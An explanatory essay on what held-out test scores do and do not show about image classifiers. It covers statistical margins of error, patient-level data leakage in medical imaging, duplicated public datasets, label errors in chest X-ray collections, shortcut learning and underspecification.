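# Does a High Score on Unseen Data Show That a Classifier Has Learned the Problem?

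## What does a score on unseen data measure?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of several categories. For example, it might sort chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". A training procedure, rather than a person, derives the rule for doing this from labelled examples, which here are old X-rays, each with a recorded answer called the label. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable values, often millions. Training changes those values little by little until the outputs match the labels. Developers then test the classifier on examples that were not used in training and report how often it was right.

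Judging programs this way became the norm in the late 1980s. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice to DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA had funded years of AI research that came with grand promises. In 1966, for example, two researchers it supported assigned students to build much of a visual system in one summer. The agency needed a way to tell whether anyone was making progress, so it defined a narrow problem, published the training data and scored every entrant on data withheld from all of them. Such a score is a good answer to a narrow question, but people often take it to show whether the program has learned to do what it was built for.

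### Why some examples stay out of training

A good score on the training examples is very weak evidence that a classifier has learned the problem. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes the extreme case of a program that stores every training image with its label and looks up the label when given the same image again. The program makes no mistakes on the training set but can only guess on a new image.

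Real networks can do this. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with random ones, so that the labels had nothing to do with the pictures. Inception, an image network, still reached 100% on the training images, but only 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing would get. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images, and it got 85.75% on the test images.

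Networks can memorise details of individual training images even when the labels are correct. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) found this in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network on ImageNet, a standard collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes, with the correct labels. They also gave each training image a second, random label, which had no effect on the network's own training. A single extra layer, whose only input was the network's final internal representation of an image, learned to produce about 70% of these random labels. That is possible only if the representation still holds details peculiar to each image, and the same layer failed on an untrained network. Memorising is not always harmful, since penalising it raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points but lowered it on another collection, CIFAR-100. The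 amount a network has memorised is therefore a poor guide to its performance on new cases, which has to be measured directly.

Developers therefore keep some labelled examples apart and use them only for measuring, which is called the holdout method. In practice they need three sets of examples. *Machine Learning* (Seldin, 2025) shows why with a simple classifier called K nearest neighbours, which compares a new case with the K most similar training cases and takes a majority vote. With K = 1 it makes no errors on the training set, because each training case is its own nearest neighbour. Training errors are therefore a poor guide to choosing K, so developers try many values on a second set and keep the one that scores best. But that best score is too high to be a fair estimate, because it was selected from many. Seldin compares this to picking an archer for a competition after one trial shot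 each. If enough poor archers take part, one of them will probably hit the bullseye. A fair estimate for the chosen classifier needs a third set that was not used to choose K.

The three sets are the training set, the tuning set and the test set. Many engineers call the tuning set the "validation set", but "tuning set" avoids confusion in medicine, where validating a tool usually means testing it. *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"*, a survey of published work, found that 58.7% of the papers used the word for tuning alone.

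### Reading a table of results

Suppose a classifier meets a test set of 1,000 X-rays, one per patient, with these (invented) results:

| | Label: pneumonia | Label: no pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier answers "pneumonia" | 80 | 90 |
| Classifier answers "no pneumonia" | 20 | 810 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Prevalence is the share of the group that has the disease, here 10%. Accuracy is the share of right answers, here 80 plus 810 out of 1,000, or 89%. A program that answered "no pneumonia" to every X-ray would have a higher accuracy, 90%. Medical papers therefore usually split accuracy into two measures. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the classifier catches (80 of 100, or 80%), and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears (810 of 900, or 90%). The program that always answers "no pneumonia" has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero.

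Most classifiers produce a number for each image, and the developers choose a threshold above which the answer counts as "pneumonia". A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a random diseased case gets a higher number than a random healthy one. If two diseased cases get 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one diseased and one healthy case. The diseased case ranks higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

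All these figures compare the classifier's answers with the labels. If a patient's label is wrong, a correct answer counts as an error, and a wrong answer that matches the label counts as correct.

### From the test set to the next patient

Nobody cares about those 1,000 patients for their own sake, since their diagnoses are already on file. The figure of interest is how the classifier will do on the next patient, and to get from one to the other statisticians treat both as coming from the same source. They call the source a distribution: a description of how often each kind of image and each label turn up together. Two quantities then need separating. The empirical error is the average penalty on the *n* test cases:

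$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here *f* is the classifier, *x<sub>i</sub>* a test image, *y<sub>i</sub>* its label and *ℓ* the loss function, which sets the penalty for each answer. The penalty is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the empirical error is the share of wrong answers, 0.11 in the table. Other penalties may suit a particular use better. In Seldin's example of a fire alarm, missing a fire costs a house worth 3,000,000 kroner, while a false call to the fire brigade costs 2,000.

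The expected error is the average penalty over everything the distribution could supply:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

With penalties of 0 and 1, this is the probability that the classifier gets the next case wrong. Nobody can compute it without the whole distribution, which nobody has. The test set gives an estimate, and Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that make the estimate a good one. They call the conditions sufficient but not strictly necessary, since weaker versions are sometimes enough.

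The test cases must be independent of the classifier. They are not independent if the developer trains on them, lets information about them leak into training, or uses them to choose between classifiers. Seldin describes a developer who tests one method, dislikes the result, trains a neural network instead and keeps it because it did better on the same test set. The network's score on that test set is biased because the test set helped to select it, whatever the developer calls the data. Grote, Genin and Sullivan conclude in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that a test set is good for only one use. Few researchers follow this strict rule with popular public datasets.

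The test cases must also be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Every case must come from the distribution that the developers want to draw conclusions about, and no case may carry information about another. A thousand X-rays of fifty patients are not a thousand independent cases. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluations in medical imaging assume that test cases are i.i.d. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that no one can test this assumption directly. In practice, it guides data collection and limits the population to which the estimate applies.

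Finally, there must be enough cases, and here the theory gives actual numbers. If the first two conditions hold, each test case is like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "error" with probability *R(f)*, and the task is to estimate the bias from *n* tosses. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the chance of a badly misleading run:

$$P\left(|\hat{R}(f) - R(f)| \geq \varepsilon\right) \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

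To get a margin at 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε. Lecture notes from Georgia Tech give the general result, with δ for the accepted risk of being misled:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 3.69. With 1,000 test cases, the margin is the square root of 3.69/2,000, or about 4.3 percentage points. With 10,000, it is about 1.4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

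So the 89% in the table stands for an expected accuracy somewhere between about 85% and 93%. The "95%" belongs to the procedure: if the developers drew many test sets and computed the range each time, at least 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. Any single range either contains it or does not. Hoeffding's margin is also a cautious one, because it ignores how variable the results are. The usual approximation by a bell curve gives a margin of about 1.9 points for the same table. But the margin on sensitivity is much wider than either, since only the 100 diseased patients count towards it. By Hoeffding's formula it is 13.6 points, so a reported sensitivity of 80% is compatible with a true one below 70%. (AUC compares pairs of cases, and needs other methods.)

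Published studies often fall short of even these modest numbers. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined 126 classification papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a leading conference on medical image computing. Only 65% used a test set. The median test set had 500 images, and a quarter had 98 or fewer. The Hoeffding margin is 6.1 points for 500 images and almost 14 for 98, while the typical gap in accuracy between a paper's two best methods was one point. Comparing two classifiers on the same images is somewhat easier than measuring one, but Christodoulou and colleagues still estimate that a one-point lead needs at least 4,000 images to be credible.

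Hoeffding's bound holds for any classifier, including a neural network, a lookup table or a coin toss, because its proof does not depend on how the classifier produces its answers. This is why the holdout method works so well for systems that nobody fully understands, and why it gives so little information about them beyond their error rate, even with more data.

### Three links from a score to a task

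"This classifier can detect pneumonia" is a much stronger claim than "this classifier is right on 89% of our test X-rays", and Freiesleben and Zezulka break the inference from the score to the ability into steps. They borrow the approach from psychological testing, where an intelligence test score shows how well someone did on some puzzles, and it takes further argument to draw a conclusion about their general ability.

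Generalisation means using the score to estimate the classifier's expected error on new data from the same distribution. For the X-ray classifier, this is the expected error on future patients at the same hospitals, with the same mix of illnesses and machines.

Extrapolation is the step to other data, such as data from another hospital. It requires performance to stay stable across the relevant alternatives, and a score on one measure to be informative about scores on others. The table above shows how easily this can fail. If the classifier moves to a clinic where half the patients have pneumonia, its accuracy drops from 89% to 85%, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Changes in the images themselves can lower accuracy more. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount how Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set in 2019, following the original procedure as closely as they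 could, and found that well-known classifiers did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures. The newer classifiers lost less than the older ones, even though their developers had had the most time to adapt to the old test set. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to small differences in how the two sets of pictures were collected, rather than to years of reuse of the old set.

The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed, and Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which classifier is better much more firmly than claims about how good any of them is. A ranking is enough for tracking progress in engineering, but a hospital needs to know how good the program itself is, because it has to know how many cases of pneumonia the program will miss.

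Conceptualisation is the last step, from performance on a family of datasets to performance on the task itself. It holds only if the labelled problem captures what people understand by the task, the data represent its categories properly, and the measure reflects success. ImageNet has weaknesses here too. It allows one label per picture, although around a fifth of the pictures have several plausible ones. Its main contest also let a program make five guesses per picture and gave full marks if any of them was right, however wrong the others were. For pneumonia, the equivalent worries are whether the labels record the disease or only somebody's note of it, and whether the collection includes mild and unusual cases.

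Independence, i.i.d. sampling and enough data support only the first of these steps. Grote and colleagues write that statistical learning theory offers no guarantee once the distribution changes.

For a disease classifier, a workable meaning of "learned the problem" is that its answers rely on signs of the disease. In pneumonia, these include the pale patches that appear on an X-ray where fluid fills the air spaces of the lung. A classifier that relied on something else in the image that tended to accompany the diagnosis would not have learned the problem in this sense, though on rival accounts it might have. The formula for expected error includes the classifier only through its answers, *f(X)*, so two classifiers that give the same answers across a distribution have the same expected error on it, whichever parts of the image those answers depend on. Testing on a million cases would shrink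 the margin of error to about a seventh of a percentage point, but the score would still not show which parts of the image the classifier relied on.

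## When are the test images or their labels not what they seem?

Hoeffding's margin holds only when the test cases are independent of the classifier and of one another. The score measures agreement with the labels, which may not match the patients' true condition. In medical imaging, dependent test cases and wrong labels can both go unnoticed, because neither can be detected from the score alone.

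### The same patient on both sides of the split

An MRI scan of a brain is a three-dimensional volume, stored as a stack of flat images called slices. Many developers train on single slices because each scan then supplies many examples. If they pool all patients' slices and divide them at random, slices of the same brain end up in both the training set and the test set. These slices look much alike, so a network can match a test slice to its neighbours in the training set and return that person's label. This is a form of leakage, which means that the classifier receives information in training that makes the test easier than real use. The network could not use this shortcut on a new patient, who has no slices in the training set.

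Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, measured how much such a split inflates the score. They trained three image networks to tell patients with Alzheimer's or Parkinson's disease from healthy people, and divided the same scans in two ways. The slice-level split assigned slices to training or testing at random, while the subject-level split kept all slices of one person on the same side. For Alzheimer's disease, on scans of 200 people from OASIS, a public collection, the networks classified 66% to 69% of test slices correctly with the subject-level split and 94% to 99% with the slice-level split. For early Parkinson's disease, on scans of another 200 people, the figures were 47% to 48% and 94% to 96%. The slice-level scores were high even though the networks had learned nothing useful about Parkinson's disease.

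Yagis and colleagues also randomly assigned a fake diagnosis to each of the 200 people from OASIS, so the images held no information about the labels. Accuracy was 49% to 53% with the subject-level split, as expected from guessing, but 94% to 96% with the slice-level split. When Zhang and colleagues trained a network on random labels, memorizing the training images did not help it classify the test images. Memorization raised accuracy with the slice-level split because the test set contained other slices from people in the training set.

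A small dataset makes the problem worse. With only 34 people from OASIS, accuracy fell to between 54% and 57% on the subject-level split but was about 99% on the slice-level split.

At least one published result fits this explanation closely. Hon and Khan had reported 96.25% accuracy on Alzheimer's disease, and their released code appeared to use a slice-level split. On the same data, Yagis and colleagues got about 97% with that split and 66% without it. The size of the inflation depends on the network, though. The networks in this experiment fitted their training data almost perfectly and did poorly on new people, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap. Yagis and colleagues cite a larger study by Wen and colleagues, with 666 people, in which accuracy was 79% without leakage and 100% with it.

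Other kinds of images carry the same risk. Pathologists' slides are so large that developers cut them into tiles. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) cites an experiment in which having tiles from the same patient in both the training and test sets inflated results by up to 41 points. *Adaptive Bidirectional Task Interaction for Joint Segmentation and Classification of Breast Ultrasound* (2026) reports that, across 1,000 random image-level splits of BUSI, a public collection of breast ultrasound images, an average of 32.5% of the test images had a duplicate or an image of the same patient in the training set.

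Leakage can also happen before the split. Developers often enlarge a dataset with rotated or mirrored copies of each image, and if they do so before dividing it, copies of the same image end up in both the training and test sets. Leakage from choosing which measurements to use is less obvious. Suppose a developer has 5,000 measurements of each brain and keeps the 20 most closely associated with the diagnosis across all patients. Among so many measurements, some will be associated with the diagnosis by chance in both the training and test patients. These associations then hold up in the test because the developer used the test labels to select them. Developers can prevent this by dividing the patients first and making every such choice with the training data alone.

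How often published studies make these mistakes is harder to say, because reviewers usually have only the written description of the methods. Young, Gates and colleagues (2025), in *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, reviewed 44 studies:

| Risk of leakage | Studies | Reported accuracy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (split by person confirmed) | 27 | 66–90% | 78.5% |
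| Unclear | 11 | 85–96% | 91.3% |
| High | 6 | 95–99% | 97.1% |

The table shows the pattern we would expect from the experiment by Yagis and colleagues, but the studies differ in their data and methods, so the table alone cannot prove that leakage produced the high scores. Young and colleagues report that the share of high-risk studies fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023, although the first figure is based on only three studies.

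Newer findings are mixed. Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, judged the risk low in 85 of 91 studies from 2025. But their search required a term such as "external validation", "bias" or "data leakage", so it favoured studies by researchers who already had such problems in mind. In dentistry, *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* found that only four of 16 publications confirmed that the data were split by patient.

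### Copies in public collections

Splitting images by patient requires knowing which patient each image came from, and public collections often leave this out. Nickparvar's compilation on Kaggle, a data science competition website, is one of the most widely used sets of brain tumour images. It merges three older collections and has no patient identifiers.

Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, compared the compilation's 1,600 test images with its 5,600 training images. They found that 460 test images, or 28.8%, had a near-duplicate in the training set. They could also trace 201 test images to an older collection that, unlike the compilation, records which patient each image came from, and 192 of these had another slice from the same patient in the training set. Testing on a second collection may not avoid the overlap. Researchers sometimes use SARTAJ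 as an outside check on classifiers trained on the compilation, but about 83% of SARTAJ is already in the compilation.

Vangala and colleagues trained nine kinds of network and scored them with and without the 460 images. Average accuracy rose by about one point when the twins were removed, although one would expect it to fall. They suggest that the twins may be harder than average, that training was too short for the networks to memorise single images, or that the task is so easy that memorising images does not help. They conclude that a stable score after removing duplicates does not prove that a test set is sound.

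Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026) offer a further explanation in *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* They audited a release of the compilation that its curator had announced as free of duplicates. They searched for mirrored and rotated copies too, and found that 1,269 of the 1,600 test images (79%) had a copy in the training set. Only 87 test images had neither a detected copy in the training set nor a known patient in common with it. The image counts suggest that both teams examined the same release. If so, at least 809 of the 1,140 test images that Vangala and colleagues kept as clean still had a copy in the training set, counting mirrored and rotated copies. Vangala and colleagues also mirrored images at random during training, so a mirrored copy would hardly have been new to their networks.

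When Duong and colleagues kept each known patient and each set of detected copies on one side of the split, accuracy was 3 to 8 points lower than when they separated only the plain duplicates. The drop is much smaller than the one for Alzheimer's disease, perhaps because a tumour is easier to see on a slice and recognising the patient adds less to accuracy.

Image collections other than brain scans have similar problems. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (2024) reports that cleaning a public collection of skin images cut one of its test sets from 348 images to 215. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found images shared between training and test sets in all seven popular general collections it examined.

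### One test set, many classifiers

A test set with no copies in it can still lose its independence through repeated use. Suppose 100 classifiers all have a true accuracy of 89%, and a developer scores each on the same 1,000 images. The scores will vary by chance around 89%, with a standard deviation of about one point. If the classifiers err independently, the best score will typically be about 91.5%. A developer who picks that classifier will report 91.5%, although its accuracy on new patients is still 89%.

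Hoeffding's margin can be widened to cover this. For *k* classifiers, all chosen before anyone sees a score, it becomes:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 images and 95% confidence, the margin grows from 4.3 points for one classifier to 6.4 points for 100 and 8.0 points for 10,000. The increase is small for so many classifiers because the margin depends on their number, *k*, only through its logarithm.

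But developers rarely choose all their classifiers in advance. They look at a score, change something and test again, and Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, point out that much of the usual theory no longer holds when each attempt depends on earlier results. In an extreme example, 100 programs guess at random on 1,000 test images, half of which show disease. If a developer reverses the answers of every program that scores below 50% and lets all 100 vote on each image, the vote will get about 60% of the test images right. With 1,000 programs, it will get about 79%. On new patients it will still get 50%. Nobody trained on the test images or saw their labels, but the scores revealed enough about the labels to raise the test result without improving diagnosis.

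Kaggle guards against this by splitting the hidden test data in two. Competitors see their scores on one part while the contest runs, and Kaggle uses their scores on the other part for the final ranking.

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same two public test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. To see whether the progress on these tests was real, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt both, as they report in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), the source of the rebuilt ImageNet test described earlier. Like the original builders, they took the ImageNet pictures from Flickr, a photo website, and hired online workers to check them. They used 10,000 pictures, uploaded in a similar period to the originals. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet classifier dropped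 from 82.9% to 72.2%.

Recht and colleagues divided the fall into three parts. In the notation used earlier, with hats for measured errors, it is:

$$\hat{R}_{new} - \hat{R}_{old} = (R_{old} - \hat{R}_{old}) + (R_{new} - R_{old}) + (\hat{R}_{new} - R_{new})$$

The first bracket is the amount by which reusing the old test set inflates the score. The second is the effect of a real difference between the two sources of pictures, and the third is the effect of chance in drawing the new sample. With 10,000 pictures, chance accounts for about one point at most, at 95% confidence.

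The main evidence against reuse of the old test as the cause of the drop was that newer classifiers lost less accuracy on the new test. Each extra percentage point on the old ImageNet test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was about 1.7. If a classifier's lead had come only from tuning on the old test, it would have shrunk on the new one.

Recht and colleagues also found direct evidence that small choices in collecting the pictures matter. Each worker saw a grid of pictures and selected those that showed a named object, such as a goldfish. The researchers built three test sets that differed in the average share of workers who had selected each picture. Compared with the original test, accuracy was about 2 points higher when that average was 93%, 3 points lower when it was 85%, and 12 points lower when it was 73%. The researchers had removed wrongly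 labelled pictures from all three sets, so the sets differed in how readily people recognised the object.

The set with 73% was meant to match the original, which scored 71% on the same measure. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, showed that the match was not as close as it looked. About ten workers had judged each picture, so the measured share was partly luck. The pool of new pictures probably contained more unclear ones, and some of these got in because they happened to be judged by a few generous workers. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping each coin in a pile ten times and keeping those that always land heads, some of which will be ordinary coins. When they had 40 workers judge each picture again, the averages were 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for the bias, they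 estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

This makes reuse unlikely to be the main cause, though it does not rule it out. Recht and colleagues concede that reuse could have lowered all the classifiers' scores by a similar amount, which their comparison would not detect. Experience on Kaggle is consistent with their results. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes a study in which rankings on the visible part of the test data predicted rankings on the hidden part very well.

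Medical researchers have reason to be wary of this reassurance. With 500 images, the median in the survey by Christodoulou and colleagues, the margin for 100 classifiers is 9.1 points. The typical lead in that survey was one point, which could easily come from luck in choosing the winner.

### Labels taken from reports

ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, does well on the checks described so far but has problems with its labels. *CLARiTy* (2025) found no patient on both sides of the dataset's official split and no exact copies among the images.

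The builders labelled these X-rays by running software over the reports that radiologists had written during treatment, so no radiologist labelled the images specifically for the dataset. The software searched for keywords linked to each disease and tried to recognise negations, such as a sentence that excludes pneumonia. CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford, was labelled in a similar way. *Enhancing diagnostic deep learning via self-supervised pretraining on large-scale, unlabeled non-medical images* describes the steps. The software first looks for listed phrases in the report's summary of the radiologist's impression. It then marks each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, with positive as the default, and combines the mentions into one label per finding. If the report does not mention a finding, the label stays blank.

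Developers must then decide what a blank means. They commonly count blanks as negative and uncertain labels as positive. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026) does this in its audit of another collection. This choice labels a finding as absent when the radiologist saw it but did not write it down.

In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2019) looked at 50 X-rays for each label in ChestX-ray14 and checked how many showed the finding. A lenient rule accepted a label if the finding could plausibly be there, while a strict rule was closer to normal clinical practice. The dataset's builders had estimated the accuracy of their labelling software on a different collection.

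| Label | Builders' estimate | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 99% | 80% | 50% |
| Fluid around the lung | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Emphysema | none given | 14% | 10% |
| Normal | 87% | 76% | 62% |

With 50 images per label, most of the figures have a margin of error of more than ten points, and one person read all the images. That person checked only the labels each image already had, so could not count findings that the labels missed. Even so, the gaps for an enlarged heart and for atelectasis are too large for the sample size to explain.

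Better software would not close these gaps, because reports leave out some of what the image shows. A radiologist may write only "no change compared to previous", or omit a finding the referring doctor already knows about. The emphysema labels failed for a simpler reason. The software did not distinguish "emphysema", which usually means a disease that destroys lung tissue, from "subcutaneous emphysema", which means air trapped under the skin. Of the X-rays with the emphysema label, 86% showed air under the skin.

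Whether such errors raise or lower a test score depends on their pattern. If 10% of the test labels were wrong at random, a perfect classifier would score 90%, so random errors make a good classifier look worse. Errors that follow something visible in the image can raise the score, because a network can learn to reproduce them. Suppose 100 test X-rays are labelled "emphysema", but 86 show air under the skin and 14 show the lung disease. A classifier that detects only air under the skin will have a measured sensitivity of 86%, although it finds none of the patients with the lung disease, while one that detects the lung disease perfectly will have a measured sensitivity of 14%. Training on labels with the same flaw makes a network more likely to detect air under the skin, which raises its test score.

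Oakden-Rayner therefore recommends a smaller test set that experts have labelled from the images themselves. For MURA, a collection of arm and hand X-rays, three radiologists labelled 207 cases this way by majority vote. A network that has merely copied the errors in its training labels will do badly on such a set.

An expert who sees only the X-ray may be wrong where the original report was right. The radiologist who wrote the report may have known that the patient had a fever, which helps in deciding whether a pale patch is pneumonia. Oakden-Rayner accepts this but argues that labels for an image classifier should record what is visible, since the classifier gets only the image. That is a good reason when the task is to describe an image, but a weaker one when the task is to find out who has pneumonia.

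Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, collected labels based on the images and labels based on the reports for 650 X-rays from Cambridge and 735 from the public collection MIMIC-CXR. At Cambridge, two consultant radiologists labelled the images without seeing the reports, and the reports without seeing the images. Fytas and colleagues then scored a wide range of classifiers against each set of labels, using AUC so that a difference in prevalence alone would not change the result. Both the scores and the rankings changed substantially between the two sets of labels, and for some diseases the best classifier by one set failed by the other. The rankings changed even though the images were the same, whereas on ImageNet the classifiers had kept their order on a new set of pictures.

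## Why can a test score not tell a shortcut from the intended rule?

Even if a test set is large and free of copies, shared patients and wrong labels, a classifier can get a high score on it by using a rule that nobody intended. Psychologists saw the same problem in a horse more than a century ago.

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a Berlin schoolteacher, was exhibiting a horse called Clever Hans that answered questions by tapping a hoof. Hans seemed able to add, spell and tell the date, even when strangers asked the questions. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes finding the explanation by changing one condition at a time. When he showed Hans numbers on cards, 98% of 42 answers were right if the questioner knew the number, but only 8% of 49 were right if nobody present knew it. With large blinders on, Hans got 89% right when he could still see the questioner, but only 2 out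 of 35 when he could not. Pfungst noticed that questioners bent forward slightly after asking, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, the questioners unknowingly jerked their heads up a little, and Hans stopped. Pfungst could control the horse's answers by making these movements on purpose.

In an ordinary demonstration, the questioner knew the answer, so a horse that watched for a head movement would have scored the same as one that could do sums, no matter how many sums the audience set.

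### Rules that pass the same test

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes the same situation for classifiers with four nested sets of rules. The largest set holds every possible rule. The second holds the rules that fit the training data, some of which, such as a lookup table of the training images, fail on anything new. The third holds the rules that also do well on an i.i.d. test, which uses new examples from the same distribution. The smallest holds the intended solution, the rule the designers wanted, which still works when incidental features of the images change. A shortcut is a rule that does well on the i.i.d. test but fails after such a change. The i.i.d. test therefore rules out the lookup table but cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution, since both pass it.

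One example is a small network that researchers trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers put the shapes in other positions, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, so it had learned to use position rather than shape.

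At least three rules fit the training pictures: one uses shape, one uses position, and one counts white pixels, which works because the moons were smaller than the stars. Nothing in the pictures or labels gave shape priority, even though people expect it to matter. Further tests can expose a shortcut only if they break the link between the feature it uses and the label. Varying the sizes of the shapes would expose a rule that counts white pixels, but a rule based on position would still pass.

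### The metal token

The same thing can happen with X-rays. Suppose a small metal token is visible on some images, as it is at some real hospitals, and that it appears mostly on images of diseased patients. A test set of 1,000 X-rays has this (invented) make-up:

| | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Token visible | 480 | 20 |
| No token | 20 | 480 |
| Total | 500 | 500 |

A rule that labels an image "diseased" whenever the token is visible gets 480 diseased and 480 healthy images right, which is 96%. A rule based on the lesion, the visible damage that the disease causes, would also score 96% if it missed 20 faint lesions and mistook 20 harmless marks for lesions. Both rules would also have the same sensitivity, specificity and, if ties count as half, AUC, all 96%.

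The rules come apart at a clinic where the token appears on half the images of each class. The token rule now gets 250 diseased and 250 healthy images right, or 50%. If the lesion rule's errors have nothing to do with the token, it still gets 96%. In general, if a share *π* of patients have the disease, and the token appears on a share *a* of diseased and *b* of healthy images, then:

$$\text{accuracy of the token rule} = \pi a + (1-\pi)(1-b)$$

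With *π* = 0.5, this gives the original 96% when *a* = 0.96 and *b* = 0.04, and 50% whenever *a* and *b* are equal, whether the token is common or rare. If the association reversed, so that *a* = 0.04 and *b* = 0.96, the rule would be right on 4% of images.

The original test set contained evidence against the token rule. That rule gets 40 images wrong, the 20 diseased ones without a token and the 20 healthy ones with one, while the lesion rule should get about 38 of them right. Hoeffding's formula gives a margin of about 21 points for 40 images, so this group is large enough to separate the two rules. The overall score does not show the difference because it gives these 40 images no more weight than any others.

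But to examine them separately, someone has to suspect the token and record which images show it. An X-ray has many other features that might correlate with the diagnosis, and a developer can check only the ones they think of.

If the token appeared on all 500 diseased images and no healthy ones, even this check would be impossible. The token would match the label on every image, so the token rule would score 100%. The same would be true of a training set from the same source, so the network could not learn from the labels that the token was irrelevant. Evidence against the token rule would have to come from outside the dataset, for example from X-rays taken elsewhere or copies with the token edited out.

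### One score, many classifiers

So far the comparison has been between two rules that a person wrote down. A neural network can represent a vast number of rules, and D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, ask what follows when many of them do equally well. Let 𝓕 be the classifiers that a training procedure could return, *R(f)* the expected error of classifier *f*, *R*<sub>min</sub> the lowest expected error in 𝓕, and *ε* a small tolerance. The classifiers with nearly the lowest error then form the set:

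$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : R(f) \leq R_{\min} + \varepsilon\}$$

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many classifiers with equally strong scores on held-out data. This is a problem only if the classifiers behave differently somewhere people use them, because the score can't then be used to choose between them.

Statisticians study a similar set, called the "Rashomon set". *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as every model whose measured error on a given dataset is within *ε* of a reference model's. Such models can disagree about individual cases, but a high score limits how often they do so on the test distribution. When there are only two possible answers, two classifiers disagree exactly where one is right and the other wrong, so their share of disagreements cannot exceed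 the sum of their error rates. For the token and lesion rules, that sum is 8% on the test distribution, but the rules disagree on half the images at the new clinic.

Two classifiers can also give an image the same label by using different features of it. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this "decision-basis multiplicity."

To see whether this happens in practice, D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes random choices in training such as the network's starting values and the order of the training examples. If the data and the design determined the rule a network learns, changing the seed would make little difference to its behavior on any data.

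D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, describe an experiment in which networks had to detect eye damage caused by diabetes in photographs of the retina. The team then tested these networks on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The AUC varied more between seeds on the new camera than the ordinary test scores would have suggested. A developer therefore could not have predicted from the ordinary scores alone how a given network would do on the new camera.

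In another experiment, which used photographs of skin conditions, the networks' overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but their accuracy on patients with the same skin type changed with the seed. Trained laypeople had estimated the skin types from photographs, so some patients may have been grouped wrongly.

Ordinary photographs gave a similar result. D'Amour and Heller report on fifty networks of one design, trained on ImageNet with different seeds. Their scores on the standard test images were nearly equal, but on pixelated, blurred or otherwise degraded copies of such images, some scores varied by orders of magnitude more. A network's score on one kind of damage also poorly predicted its score on another. The pattern persisted even in a larger network that had first trained on 300 million additional images.

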